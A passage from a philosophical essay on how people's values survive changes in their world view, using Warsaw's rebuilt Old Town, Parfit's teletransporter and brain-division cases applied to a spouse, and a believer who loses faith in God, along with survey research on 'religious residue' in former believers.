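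It may seem too convenient for the woman to recover a lost place by changing her mind about what places are, but she could support her new view by considering how she thought before the war. If she never believed that the town was disappearing when a neighbour replaced a roof, she was not identifying it with its material even then. She should also check that the new view doesn't count too many things as the Old Town. If form alone were enough, a full-size copy in another country would also be the Old Town, and perhaps so would one of the recreations of World Heritage Sites in the video game *Minecraft* that Matthes discusses in his book. She could rule these out by requiring the same site and a community that continues the life of the old one.

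Matthes (2016), in *The ethics of historic preservation*, describes the philosopher Robert Elliot's moral worry that people who believe they can restore nature will feel free to destroy it. Elliot argued that a wild place is valuable partly because it developed without human intervention, and that no restoration can bring back that part of its value. The Old Town's history was a human one, so human rebuilding can continue it. But saying that the town survived should not make its destruction seem any less serious. The woman may have recovered the town and still have lost the staircase in her parents' house, with its steps worn hollow by generations of feet.

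By Matthes's account, a wall from 1950 can't connect her with the eighteenth century, because it didn't exist then. But the ground beneath it did, just as the ground at Gettysburg was there in 1863 although today's grass was not. The wall can connect her with the people who rebuilt the city. The Organization of World Heritage Cities' *40 years of the Warsaw Old Town on the UNESCO World Heritage* (2020) treats the listing as honouring the work of the restorers, architects and craftsmen. So the rebuilt town has acquired a historical value that the town of 1939 could not have had, whether or not it is the same town.

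Preserving the material can even damage what people value. Matthes reports that John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Andrew Light suggest people deciding what to do with a place should ask which future would best continue its story. They warn that conservation can turn a lived-in place into a museum piece. Somhegyi gives the example of carved masks that the Makonde people of East Africa wear in ceremonies and traditionally burn afterward, to rid them of evil spirits. The Historical Museum in Oslo has exhibited masks that were not burned. We have reason to keep such a mask in its case if we think of it as a piece of carved wood, but we may have reason to burn it if we think of it as part of the ceremony.

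## A loved person and a replica

Someone who thinks of a town as something people maintain by replacing its parts can believe that Warsaw's Old Town survived the war. A man's body also replaces most of its cells several times in his life, and his wife has no reason to mourn the old ones. It is less clear what she should feel if a machine replaced all of him at once.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes such a machine, the teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's brain and body, destroying them as it does so, and sends the record to Mars by radio. A replicator there builds an exact copy of the traveller out of new matter. The copy seems to remember pressing the button a moment ago, and his lip has the same cut that the traveller got while shaving that morning.

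Suppose Peter uses the machine and his wife, Nina, meets the replica on Mars. The replica seems to remember their wedding, loves her, and expects her to love him. He is qualitatively identical to Peter, meaning exactly like him. It doesn't follow that he is numerically identical to Peter, meaning the same man, since two billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two. Some readers of science fiction think the teletransporter is just a fast way to travel. Others think Peter died when he pressed the button and someone else now has his memories.

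In a second version of the story, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves Peter's body in place but damages his heart. He walks out of the booth and learns that he will die within days. By video link, his healthy replica promises to love Nina, look after the children and finish the book that Peter is writing. It is much harder to believe that the replica is Peter in this version, because there are two men and neither feels it when the other pinches himself. Yet the replica is just as he was in the first version, so if he was Peter then but isn't now, the only reason is what happened to the man on Earth.

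### Why someone with the same qualities won't do

People resist exchanging those they love, even in cases that involve no machine. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, imagines parents who could exchange their small child, Ada, for Eva, who has every quality they value in Ada and sleeps better. Ada would flourish in her new family and is too young to notice the change. If the parents accepted because Eva compared well, we would doubt that they loved Ada. If Ada died and they then adopted Eva, they might love Eva deeply, but she would not make up for the loss of Ada the way a new copy can make up for a lost book.

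Functional recovery would direct Nina to someone who does everything that Peter did. Suppose after Peter's death a man called Leo shares the housework, helps to raise the children and keeps her company in the evenings, all as well as Peter did. If she valued Peter only as a means to these things, she has lost nothing. The replica is a harder case because he also has Peter's character and apparent memories. Philosophers who agree that Leo cannot replace Peter give different reasons, and not all of them count against the replica.

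David Velleman's reason is that people have a worth that makes it wrong to exchange them for anything, including each other. On Kreft's account of his view, to respect someone is to acknowledge this worth, and to love someone is to see it in how they walk and talk, and so to lower one's emotional defences. Nina would then be wrong to treat either Leo or the replica as a replacement for Peter. But the replica is a person too, and he walks and talks exactly as Peter did, so she might well come to love him in his own right. Kreft objects that Velleman cannot explain why Peter's death hurts Nina so differently from how it hurts a neighbour who respected him. On Velleman's view, they differ like someone who saw a car crash and someone who read about it, whereas Kreft thinks a bereaved lover is more like someone who was in the crash.

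Niko Kolodny explains Nina's special loss by her marriage. On his view, to love someone is to believe that you have a valuable kind of relationship with them, and a relationship consists partly of what has happened between two people. Similarly, Cohen valued his eraser because it was his. Nina has no such history with Leo. Unless the replica is Peter, she has none with the replica either, because he did not exist on the day of the wedding he seems to remember.

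Kolodny can therefore explain why Nina's love doesn't pass to the replica automatically. It is harder for him to explain why a new marriage to the replica wouldn't eventually make up for the old one. Kreft points out that bereaved parents who have another child may have an equally valuable relationship with that child. If they loved the first child for the sake of a relationship of that type, they should be as well off as before. In *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*, Díez and Iacona (2021) object that people can also have reasons to love someone with whom they have no relationship, as in unrequited love.

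Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, gives history a different role. He thinks the history that lovers share makes each irreplaceable to the other. He asks readers to imagine that a close friend will move to a planet exactly like Earth and do well there, while an exact duplicate takes over her life here. Most people would still feel that they had lost something. Grau calls the value that makes us refuse such a swap "unique value" and classifies it as a kind of extrinsic final value.

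That might seem to turn Peter into a relic, like Lincoln's pen. It also invites an objection from Díez and Iacona, who imagine a couple, Alf and Betty, who once painted their house together. Even if that matters to Alf, he need not love any other woman who has painted a house with him. Grau (2015) offers an answer to both worries in *L'amour*. He says the beloved's history matters because she matters, not the other way round. Her history distinguishes her from an exact duplicate, but it need not be an additional attraction. On this account, neither Leo nor the replica can take Peter's place, however much Nina likes them.

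### Love and proper names

Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, defends a comparison that Robert Kraut drew in 1986 between love and proper names. A general term such as "stapler" applies to anything that fits the right description, whereas a name can refer to a person who doesn't fit the speaker's description. For example, someone whose only belief about the singer Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist" is wrong about him but still refers to him. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, this is because a chain of past uses connects the name to the man. Kraut thinks that love can attach to a person in the same way. Peter's jokes may have attracted Nina, but she came to love Peter himself, and she would not love another man just because he told the same jokes.

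Kraut also assumes that people's origins are essential to them. If so, nothing that began in a replicator can be Peter. Nina's friends might call the replica "Peter", but that would be a second use of the name, as when a son is named after his father.

Amelie Rorty criticised this comparison in the same year. She thought that people who want to be loved for themselves, and not for their yellow hair, are really worried about whether the love will last. She defended a kind of love she called "dynamically permeable", in which each person changes through loving the other and keeps seeing the other afresh. She wrote that a man would be a lunatic to love a woman at sixty exactly as he had loved her at twenty.

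Grau replies that Rorty confuses three meanings of "rigid" love: love for a person rather than for a set of qualities, love that survives any change in the person, and love that wants the person never to change. Kraut meant only the first, and he accepted that every love has its limits. Someone who loves a set of qualities has more reason to fear change, because change could remove those qualities. Grau also shows that the wish to be loved for oneself is more than a wish for love to last. A man with a month to live knows that his relationship will soon end, but he may still care whether his lover loves him or only his skill at croquet.

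Díez and Iacona raise a related difficulty. If Betty loves Alf simply as Alf, she has no reason to stop when he starts spending every night playing video games with his friends, but many people would say that she does. Grau can agree with them, because he distinguishes the qualities that ground love from the person who is loved. Betty can love Alf and respond to his qualities without being ready to exchange him for another man who has them.

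Rorty's kind of love could continue with the replica almost without a break. The replica would respond to Nina as Peter would have, and he has apparent memories of everything Peter and Nina went through. Leo would have to start from the beginning. Grau takes this to be the important difference between Rorty and Kraut. Rorty seems to value a shared past for what it makes possible later, and a perfect copy of its effects would make the same things possible. Kraut and Grau care about the past itself, so they think the replica has only a simulated history.

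The comparison with names explains why Nina's love remains directed at Peter wherever he goes, but it doesn't settle whether he went to Mars, which we must know before we can apply it.

### The lover's loss and the wrong to the beloved

Kreft argues that a theory of love must explain two things about irreplaceability. One is the lover's attitude, which leaves Nina personally injured by a loss that others merely regret. The other is moral. If Ada's parents agreed to the exchange in a moment of confusion and then came to their senses, they would feel guilty toward Ada for having treated her as replaceable, even if they learned that she was better off.

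Harry Frankfurt, who thinks of love as unconditional care that needs no reasons, can explain the injury. But on his view the parents have only acted against their own ends, which doesn't explain guilt toward the child. Kreft thinks that Velleman can explain the guilt but not the injury, and that Kolodny doesn't fully explain either. She proposes that love is a desire for an open-ended "deep conversation" with someone as a person, in which each tries to understand and develop the other's outlook on the world. The conversation doesn't have to involve words, and she counts throwing a baby in the air and catching it as an example. She explains the guilt by the beloved's worth as a person and the injury by the desire for this conversation.

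Leo might be willing to have such conversations, but Nina doesn't want them with him. The replica could resume her last conversation with Peter mid-sentence. Kreft denies that even an exact replica could make up for a person's death, and suggests that a grieving lover who longs for one may be hoping to be deceived. But her proposal does not fully explain what Nina would be missing. If Nina wants good conversation of this kind, the replica can provide it. If she wants conversation with Peter himself, we are assuming that she is attached to a particular man, and the conversation does not explain why.

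Moral considerations are more helpful in the Branch-Line Case. Suppose Nina decided that her husband was safe on Mars and left to join him while Peter was dying on Earth. Peter could reasonably feel that she had wronged him, whatever she believed about the replica. Even if she ought to love the replica, she shouldn't stop loving Peter while he is alive.

### Parfit on persons and Mary Smith

Many people believe that a person is something separate from his body and experiences, such as a soul. Parfit defends reductionism, the view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of linked physical and mental events. If Nina accepted reductionism, her new world model would still contain Peter, but no separate self that either travelled to Mars or did not.

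Parfit defines psychological connectedness as direct mental links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many links over a day as there are over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man may remember almost nothing of a day twenty years ago and still be continuous with the man who lived it, because each day since was strongly connected to the next. Parfit uses "Relation R" for connectedness, continuity or both.

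Parfit argues that Relation R is what matters in survival, and that its cause makes no difference. If an unreliable treatment happens to cure someone, the cure is as good as any other. Likewise, Peter's replica is R-related to Peter, so Parfit thinks teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival.

He then applies this to love. In an imaginary community, everyone over thirty enters a replicator once a year, which destroys the old body and makes a replica that has not aged. Parfit imagines falling in love with one of these people, Mary Smith. He thinks that he ought to love the replica she leaves behind, in the sense that the best kind of love would continue. He considers four explanations of a refusal and thinks that each is a bad reason:

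- He believes that the replica lacks some deep further fact that made Mary herself. Reductionists deny that any such fact exists.
- He believes that replication is nearly as bad as death, so he grieves. Parfit thinks that it is about as good as survival.
- He loved Mary's particular body. Parfit doubts that anyone loves in this way, since even a purely physical obsession could pass to an identical twin's body.
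- His love has ended for no reason, which would make it an inferior kind of love.

Parfit agrees that Mary's twin could not simply take her place, because love between two people involves a shared history. Unlike the twin, the replica has quasi-memories of that history, which are like memories except that they may come from someone else's experiences.

The list omits a lover who refuses to transfer his love because he still loves Mary. A widower's love hasn't ended, with or without a reason. Parfit would tell him that Mary has lost nothing that matters, but that is a claim about what Mary should have wanted for herself. *Persons in Prospect* argues that Parfit uses "what matters in survival" for several different questions, including why people should want to survive and what kind of survival is worth wanting. Love raises a further question. Mary may have been content to leave a replica who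 would carry on her plans, and her husband may agree that this was good enough for her and still miss her.

The same gap appears in Parfit's discussion of the Branch-Line Case. He compares Peter's last days with the half-hour before someone falls asleep, having taken a pill that will make him forget that half-hour. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter under his razor telling him about a decision he had made. He did not remember writing it. He concludes that a few days' overlap with the replica makes little difference, although an overlap of forty years would. Nina could tell the replica about Peter's last days, as the letter told Parfit about his decision. But she would be telling him about a death, and Parfit admits that his view is especially hard to believe in this case.

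He also considers the possibility that Thomas Nagel is right and a person is essentially a particular brain. Mary would then have died in her first replicator, but we could still use the concept of a series-person, a series of R-related brains and bodies, much as a phoenix would be a series of birds. Love for a series-person would still be love for an individual with a continuous history. Nina's attachment then has an object that exists in the new model and survives the journey. It is difficult to say whether this is the object she had always loved, because before anyone used the machine, Peter the person and Peter the series-person were always in the same place, and she had no occasion to prefer one to the other.

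### The argument from below

Parfit's argument that identity does not matter has a simple form, which Mark Johnston calls the argument from below. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, states it as follows:

1. Personal identity consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact consists in certain others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
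3. So personal identity cannot have such importance. Only one or more of the other facts can.

In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), Johnston rejects the second premise because it leads to an absurd conclusion. If everything consists in fundamental particles and their movements, the premise implies that nothing matters, because no particle matters in itself. He thinks a painting can be valuable for its own sake even though its paint and canvas are not, and that the same is true of people.

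Parfit replied by limiting the premise to cases in which the relation between the facts is purely conceptual. Someone who knows that a small group of trees is growing on a hill learns nothing new about the hill on hearing that there is a copse there. Parfit thought the same was true of identity. An oracle who had told Peter everything about his future body and mind could add no further fact by saying whether he would survive. The limited premise does not imply that only particles can matter, because someone could know about every particle in a man and still have much to learn about him.

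Johnston answered that nobody could know that persons are like this just by thinking about the concept of a person. Parfit had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in separate selves. Hidalgo concludes that Parfit fails to meet the objection and turns to a more radical reductionism from Buddhist philosophy. A defender of Parfit could say that we need evidence only to establish that there are no souls. Once we know that there is nothing on the hill except trees, whether to speak of a copse is a question about words, and perhaps the same is true of whether to call the replica "Peter" once we know that there are no souls.

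But the argument would still have another weakness. Suppose villagers love their copse and replace each tree that dies until none of the originals remain. They may be satisfied with this, but would object if somebody moved all the present trees to another hill. They agree that the copse is just trees, but they need the idea of the copse to say which facts about trees they care about. Nina may similarly need the idea of Peter to say which facts about brains and experiences matter to her.

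Even if we accept the argument from below, it does not follow that Nina should love the replica. Peter's identity may consist partly in the continued existence of his brain, which the scanner destroyed, and Parfit needs separate arguments to show that Relation R matters more than the brain does. Rescue by composition does not settle that question either. If Peter turns out to consist of a brain, a body and linked experiences, then by default Nina's love for him transfers to all of them together, as parts of him. The rule was not designed for a machine that keeps the links and destroys the rest.

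### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

Johnston also thinks that ordinary concern for particular people does not depend on a theory of what people are. The "superlative selves" in his title are separate selves of the kind that reductionists reject. Nina did not start to love Peter because she concluded that he had a soul. If she learns that he has none, she still has her reason for loving him.

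Grau quotes a related defence from a 1992 essay by Johnston, who says that we find it natural to care especially about ourselves and those close to us, and that reflection has not so far shown this to be unreasonable. If critics demand proof that such concern makes the world go better, Johnston asks what justifies caring whether it does, and thinks the two concerns are equally basic. Grau also quotes Kenneth Henley, who calls valuing individuals nonrational, since any reason we gave for it could apply to someone else, but not irrational.

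This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reductionism alone should make Nina indifferent between Peter and a copy. It is weaker for people whose love rests on a theory. If Nina loved Peter as an immortal soul she had known in a previous life, she would lose her reason for loving him in that way by becoming a reductionist. She might also love him as the man across the breakfast table, but she would have to find that out.

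Naturalness also provides only a presumption, as Johnston accepts. People have found it natural to want revenge and to care little about foreigners, and many have changed their minds on reflection. The presumption is probably weakest in cases that have never arisen in ordinary life. Díez and Iacona think that we have no clear intuition about whether Romeo has reasons to love an exact replica of Juliet. He would love her if he did not know she was a replica, and his attitude could easily change when he found out. The small children who wanted their own blankets back from a copying machine were more certain, but they were attached to an object rather than a spouse.

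The most important limit on Johnston's defence is that it protects Nina's concern for Peter but does not settle whether the replica is Peter. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for identity can accept everything Johnston says about ordinary concern and still conclude that Nina should love the man on Mars, because he is her husband. To dispute that, Johnston would need a view about what people are, but ordinary concern was not supposed to depend on that kind of theory.

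### One person becoming two

In another of Parfit's cases, which Hidalgo summarises, a surgeon transplants each half of Peter's brain into a separate body just like his. The two resulting men, A and B, wake up with Peter's character and seem to remember his life. If Peter is both A and B, then A must be B, because identity is transitive and symmetric. But A can be in the kitchen while B is in the garden, so they are two men. Nothing favours A over B, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is Peter. It also seems wrong to say that Peter has died, since people can survive the loss of half their brain.

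Parfit calls the question of what happened to Peter empty. It is like asking whether a chess club still exists after splitting into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club, when we already know everything about its members and meetings. Even if the question is empty, Nina still has to decide whom to live with.

Marriage is not the only practice affected, because many values assume that minds cannot be copied, divided or merged. Suppose we think that everyone should have an equal say in elections, and a candidate makes a thousand copies of himself before polling day. If the copies can vote, he can in effect win the election by copying himself, but if they cannot, a thousand people have no vote. Our belief in equality did not prepare us for this choice, because we formed it when nobody could be copied.

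Nina could love both men, A and B. This claim is easier to defend after a division than after teletransportation because, as Grau notes, both men have the very same past and origin that Peter had. Anyone who rejects the replica because he lacks that history must accept A and B equally. They resemble the two halves of the grandfather's ring in Matthes's example.

But A and B, unlike rings, can make demands on Nina. Both remember her promising to put them before everyone else, and she can't keep that promise to both. They will also become less alike, so Nina might love both as Peter at first but later love them as two rather different men. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams's suggestion that, as copies of one person diverged, someone who loved one of them would become surer of what in particular she loved.

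If Nina valued them only as instances of Peter, so that either would do, she would no longer love an individual. Williams compares this with loving an opera and going to whatever performance of *Figaro* is on nearby. Nina would be treating her husband as what Goodman called an allographic work. Parfit agrees that this would be very different from ordinary love, and adds that a type of person could never love her back.

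Alternatively, Nina could conclude that Peter no longer exists and love neither man. This avoids any contradiction, but it is very hard to accept. If the transplant that produced B had failed, Nina would have been delighted to have A home, and few people would have told her to grieve. It would be strange if A lost his claim on her love because a separate operation had succeeded. Nina would also be turning away two people who love her and did nothing to forfeit her love.

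Her third option is to admit that her attachment doesn't settle this case. In a passage that Parfit quotes, W. V. Quine similarly warned against assuming that words have more logical force than our past needs have given them. Parfit replied that imaginary cases reveal strong beliefs about ourselves, not just about words. In an interview with the magazine The ORB, Johnston is closer to Quine. He says that people apply terms using rough generalisations that work well in ordinary cases, like "birds can fly", rather than by grasping necessary and sufficient conditions. If love follows a person in the way that a name does, it may give no guidance in cases where the use of the name is unsettled.

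This response seems the most accurate, because it explains why Nina could know every fact about the operation and still not know what to do. She would be deciding to extend her attachment, and it would be misleading to describe the result as what she had really loved all along. But her love for Peter still gives her clear reasons not to want either man to suffer, and not to regard B as a spare in case A dies. It doesn't settle how to share the things she had promised to only one man, and A and B should have a say in that.

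Merging raises the reverse problem. Parfit imagines a socialist who loves Wagner fusing with a conservative who hates him, which produces a tone-deaf floating voter. He suggests that the fusion's value to each of them depends on how closely they are connected to the resulting person and on what they think of that person's features. If Peter fused with another man, Nina could perhaps love the resulting person to some degree. But if the other man was also somebody's husband, the resulting person would remember both weddings, and neither wife could have all of him without depriving the other.

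What Nina should do about the original teletransporter depends partly on when she has to decide. Before Peter presses the button, she has good reason to ask him to take the spaceship, because nobody doubts that the man who gets off it will be Peter. Once he has pressed it, she can't bring him back by rejecting the replica, who has done nothing wrong and believes he has just left home. She may come to love the replica while still grieving for Peter.

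## Gods and ancestral spirits that turn out not to exist

Nina may never settle what happened to Peter when he pressed the button, but she knows she married him. Someone who loved God and then stops believing has to conclude that the one she loved never existed. Her new world model doesn't contain God, just as relativity doesn't contain Vulcan, so composition can't recover God. Functional recovery can offer her more, because a religion does many things for its members. But it may not help with her love of God if she would have loved God without those benefits.

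### Loving God for God's own sake

Rabi'a of Basra was a Muslim mystic who died in 801. In a prayer that the Persian poet Attar attributed to her about four centuries later, she asks God to burn her in hell if she worships from fear of hell, and to shut her out of paradise if she worships in hope of paradise. She asks him not to withhold his eternal beauty from her if she worships him for his own sake.

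Her last request might look like a request for a reward, but she is asking for God, not for something God supplies that could in principle come from elsewhere. In the same way, a woman who longs to see her absent husband isn't treating him as a means to the experience of seeing him.

Suppose Ruth, a schoolteacher, has prayed every morning for thirty years. Her religion has guided her in how to treat people, given her company at weekly services, and consoled her when her brother died. She also loves God as Rabi'a did. We can distinguish this love from the benefits of her religion by asking what she would have accepted in place of that religion while she still believed. If a secular club had offered her equally good advice, friends and comfort, she might have been glad to join, but she would have gone on praying.

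Now Ruth becomes convinced that there is no God. She can look for guidance in moral philosophy or in the example of people she admires, and for company in a choir. Consolation is harder to recover, because she was consoled by the belief that her brother was alive with God. Friends can comfort her, but they can't give her that reason for comfort without deceiving her. She loved God for his own sake, so her love had no further purpose that could guide her to a replacement.

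### Despair, the nearest thing to God, and going back

Arbital considers someone who believed that goodness is simply whatever God wants, a view that philosophers call divine command theory, and who then realises that there is no God. Yudkowsky describes three responses:

- Despair over a gap in the universe that nothing can fill.
- Find the closest thing to a God, and base the theory on that instead.
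- Give up the theory, go back to the feelings that came before it, and attach them to the new world model.

Consistency doesn't determine which of these responses to choose, just as it didn't for warmth. Yudkowsky argues only that a person who is still confused might reasonably prefer to go back rather than find a substitute for God, and might prefer either over despair.

This is sensible advice about right and wrong. Ruth's pupils need her as much as before, and she probably cared about them before she had any theory about why she should. She could preserve the form of her old theory by obeying the nearest thing to a God, perhaps a very wise judge, but that form was attractive only because of a factual mistake.

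Going back too far is risky. Arbital includes the argument that people reached some of their most precious moral beliefs through false ones. For example, the belief that all sapient beings should have rights may owe something to the belief that God created all souls equal, and Christian theology seems to have helped inspire opposition to slavery. Someone who kept only the feelings she was born with might lose the belief in rights along with the theology.

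The three responses look different when Ruth applies them to her love. Despair is a poor response to losing a moral theory, but something like it is normal after losing someone you love, and Ruth can grieve without deciding that nothing matters. Looking for the nearest thing to God would be like sending Nina to Leo. Ruth might come to love the natural world or a living teacher, but neither would be the God she missed.

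Going back might recover some of the feelings behind her love. Perhaps she felt awe at the night sky as a child, and only later learned to direct it towards a creator. The sky is still there, and she can feel awe at it again. Gratitude for being alive is harder to redirect, because people are normally grateful to someone. And if her love began in prayer, with a sense that somebody was listening, she may have no earlier feeling to return to.

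Yudkowsky also suggests asking what you would have grown up to value if you had always known the truth and nobody had told you to despair over it. Someone who had always known that heat is the motion of particles would probably value it in that form. If Ruth had always known that there was no God, she would presumably have cared about her pupils just as much, but she would never have loved God. So by this test she should keep her morality and give up her love of God. It isn't clear that she should accept this result, because a widower who asked what he would have valued if he had never met his wife would similarly conclude that he should give up his love for her.

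One of Yudkowsky's examples does involve devotion to a particular being. He imagines aliens born with a tendency to treat their Hive Queen's commands as right, because they sense that she knows everything. Then they begin to suspect that she doesn't. They have no earlier feeling to go back to, because they were born with this one. They might decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible, though Yudkowsky thinks they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.

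These aliens are luckier than Ruth because their queen did exist, even though they were wrong about what she was like. Similarly, a believer who comes to think that God is good but not all-powerful may have to change what he prays for, but he can go on loving the same God.

### Ancestors who are not there to be pleased

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks how an AI should help a person who values the happiness of ghosts if ghosts don't exist. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. Wentworth's general point is that people infer the existence of most of what they value rather than observing it directly, and they can be wrong.

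Demski's follow-up of the same name (2021) raises the obvious reply that if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, so there is no problem. Demski therefore gives the ghosts a bigger role. In the new example, you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you give this as the reason people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that the ghosts don't exist. You could respond in at least four ways, and Demski describes all but the abstract one.

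| Response | What happens to honesty | What happens to the wish to please the ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the other values without the ghosts | You keep it on some other basis | You drop it |
| Adopt a more abstract idea of pleasing ancestors | You keep it for a version of the old reason | You generalise it |
| Drop everything that the ghosts justified | You drop it | You drop it |
| Decide case by case | You keep it if you would have come to value it anyway | You drop it |

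The belief in ghosts gave people a reason to be honest. The need to trust one's neighbours can also give them a reason, so keeping honesty on that basis recovers a function of the old belief. People who drop everything that the ghosts justified still have pleasures such as beauty and dancing, as long as the dancing isn't ceremonial. People who decide case by case try to separate the values that the ghosts merely explained from those that they distorted.

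Strictly applied, functional recovery could lead you to drop honesty. Suppose you were honest only to please your ancestors, and you wanted to please them for their own sake. If your new world model doesn't include them, you can't recover the value of honesty by asking what further purpose pleasing them served, because it served none. When a new world model leaves out something people valued for its own sake, they can also lose their reasons for valuing the means to it. In practice, honesty would probably survive, because it serves other purposes and many people come to value it for its own sake.

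The abstract response needs closer examination when the ancestor is a particular person. Suppose Mei sets out food for her grandmother's spirit, then stops believing in spirits. Her grandmother did exist, and had tastes and wishes. Mei can no longer please her, but she can still keep the promises she made to her grandmother, remember her accurately, and do what she would have wanted. Many people who don't believe in spirits honour the dead in these ways. Mei still loves the same woman, though she has to accept that her grandmother is gone.

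Ruth could likewise resolve to do what God would want if God existed. But what Mei's grandmother would have wanted depends on what she was actually like, whereas if there is no God, Ruth can consult only the scriptures and her own idea of God. She would be following an ideal, like someone who models himself on a character in a novel, and though that may be a good way to live, the ideal is not someone she can love.

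Demski does not choose among the responses. He points out that you might be able to predict your own reaction to the news and still not trust it. You might want to know how you would react if you were wiser and had time to think, and you would not want an AI to treat your first reaction as proof of what you really valued.

### Loss or crisis

Some people who discuss ontological crises online deny that a discovery like Ruth's creates any difficulty for her values. They compare her to a child who comes home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, and finds that she was too busy to make it. The child is disappointed, but he still values cake, and nobody needs to translate his values into a new world model. Similarly, Ruth may still be someone who would love God if there were a God. On this view, her discovery is a loss but not a crisis, because she has learned that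 the world contains less of what she values than she thought.

The similarity between her two world models supports this view. Both contain Ruth, other people and ordinary objects, and the only difference is that the first has one god and the second has none. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, had to replace its whole description of the physical world.

Whether the comparison works depends on how God figures in a believer's values. Let *g* be 1 if God exists and 0 if not, and let *h* measure how well human life goes. Three believers might score possible worlds in these ways:

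- Anna uses *U* = 20*g* + *h*. When she learns that *g* = 0, every outcome loses 20 points, but a world with *h* = 8 is still 5 points better than one with *h* = 3. She has lost something precious, and still has as much reason as before to improve human life.
- Ben uses *U* = *g* × *h*, because he thinks that human life is good only if God exists. Every outcome now scores 0. His values are still well defined, but they give him no reason to prefer one outcome to another.
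- Clara's *U* has a value only when *g* = 1, because she can't describe a world at all except as God's creation. Her values now give no answer, like those of de Blanc's agent.

Only Clara faces an ontological crisis in the strict sense, and the child without a cake is like Anna. Critics of the comparison reply that many believers are more like Ben or Clara. For these believers, God is the reason other things are good, rather than one good thing among others, whereas the child can value cake whether or not this one exists. In LessWrong's description of the crisis, which fits Clara best, the believer's goals become obsolete or even nonsensical, and she has to reconstruct her preferences to suit the new world view.

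Some critics go further and say that a truly devout person can't imagine herself as an unbeliever, and wouldn't accept that the unbeliever she might become was carrying on her purposes. On this view, when she loses her faith, one agent replaces another in the same body. One answer is that believers may feel this way because their religion encourages them to, and may deny it once they have left. Something must also guide the reconstruction, and if Clara gave up her faith because she cared about the truth, she had at least that value before and after.

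The comparison is inadequate even for someone like Anna, because the child wanted a cake, and one baked tomorrow will do. A closer comparison would be a girl who has written to a penfriend for years and then learns that her uncle invented the penfriend and wrote the replies. She might still love a friend like that, but no friend she makes later will be the one she thought she was writing to. Kripke similarly argued that even a real detective who matched the Sherlock Holmes stories in every detail would not be Holmes, because Holmes is fictional. If love attaches to individuals as names do, Ruth's readiness to love any being who fitted the description of God is a more general preference that has outlasted her love for God.

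A theologian could reply that God is a special case. If only one being could possibly be all-powerful and perfectly good, loving whoever fits that description would be the same as loving God in particular. This is a good reply if Ruth loved God under that description, but it is less convincing if she loved someone who she believed had answered her on particular mornings, because nobody had answered her.

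Ruth's loss also differs from a bereavement. A widow really did share those years with her husband, whereas Ruth has to accept that thirty years of conversation were one-sided. Like Ruth, the admirers of Lincoln's hat may have been wrong all along, but the hat they admired exists even if it never belonged to Lincoln.

### What people keep after leaving a religion

If most believers were like Ben, we might expect them to stop caring about other people when they lost their faith. Surveys suggest that this is not what usually happens. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021), in *Religious residue*, compared people who were religious with people who used to be and people who never had been. They carried out three studies:

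- 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their religious lives, their helpfulness to others and their attitudes towards God. About 21% had formerly been religious.
- 1,626 people from the same places, with equal numbers in the three groups, could also donate part of their payment to Save the Children or volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey.
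- 31,604 people in New Zealand took part in an annual survey, from which the researchers used data for 2009 to 2017.

Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* that, in all three places in the first study, religious people scored highest on measures such as religiosity and concern for others, followed by the formerly religious and then the never religious. The same order appeared in donations to charity, but not in the time that volunteers offered for the extra survey, where religious people gave more than both other groups. In New Zealand, volunteering was about twice as common among religious people as among the non-religious, but volunteers who left religion in a given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

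Young points out that the first two studies asked about religious identity at the start, which may have prompted people with a religious past to present themselves as generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to matter, because participants answered so many other questions. Young also suggests that people who volunteer may come to see themselves as volunteers, whatever their religion, so the New Zealand result may reflect the persistence of volunteering rather than of religion. This second doubt matters less here, because if volunteering persists as part of people's identity, it no longer depends on God, whatever first led them to it.

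The averages also need careful interpretation, because a group can score halfway between two others if each member kept half of what they had, or if some members kept everything and others nothing. A person can also stop calling herself religious but still believe in God, in which case her world model, unlike Ruth's, still includes God.

Later research has found residue elsewhere. *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously* (DeWall and Van Tongeren) reports three studies with 2,214 participants that support the same hypothesis for spending on religious products. The pattern is now familiar enough that *Examining the Religious Residue Among Racial-Ethnically Diverse Sexual Minorities* (Todd, 2026) takes it as the starting point for studying one population. Politics seems to be an exception, since people who leave a religion tend to become more liberal.

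People may keep some beliefs and attitudes without having chosen to recover them. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Casper, Fuller and Swanson studied 925 people to see how negative religious beliefs linger, even though people who leave a religion may be eager to discard them. A man who still flinches at the thought of hell has not decided that his fear was worth keeping. Someone's generosity may also persist from habit, but she can then reflect on it and decide that she has good reason to be generous.

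People who leave may also have had time to prepare. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* treats loss of faith as a gradual process involving identity, world view and emotion, and so surveyed secondary-school pupils three times over a year. Someone who doubts for years can find other friends and other reasons for what she does while she still half believes. Ruth's sudden discovery would probably be harder to bear, and surveys that mostly reach people who lost their faith gradually could underestimate how hard it would be.

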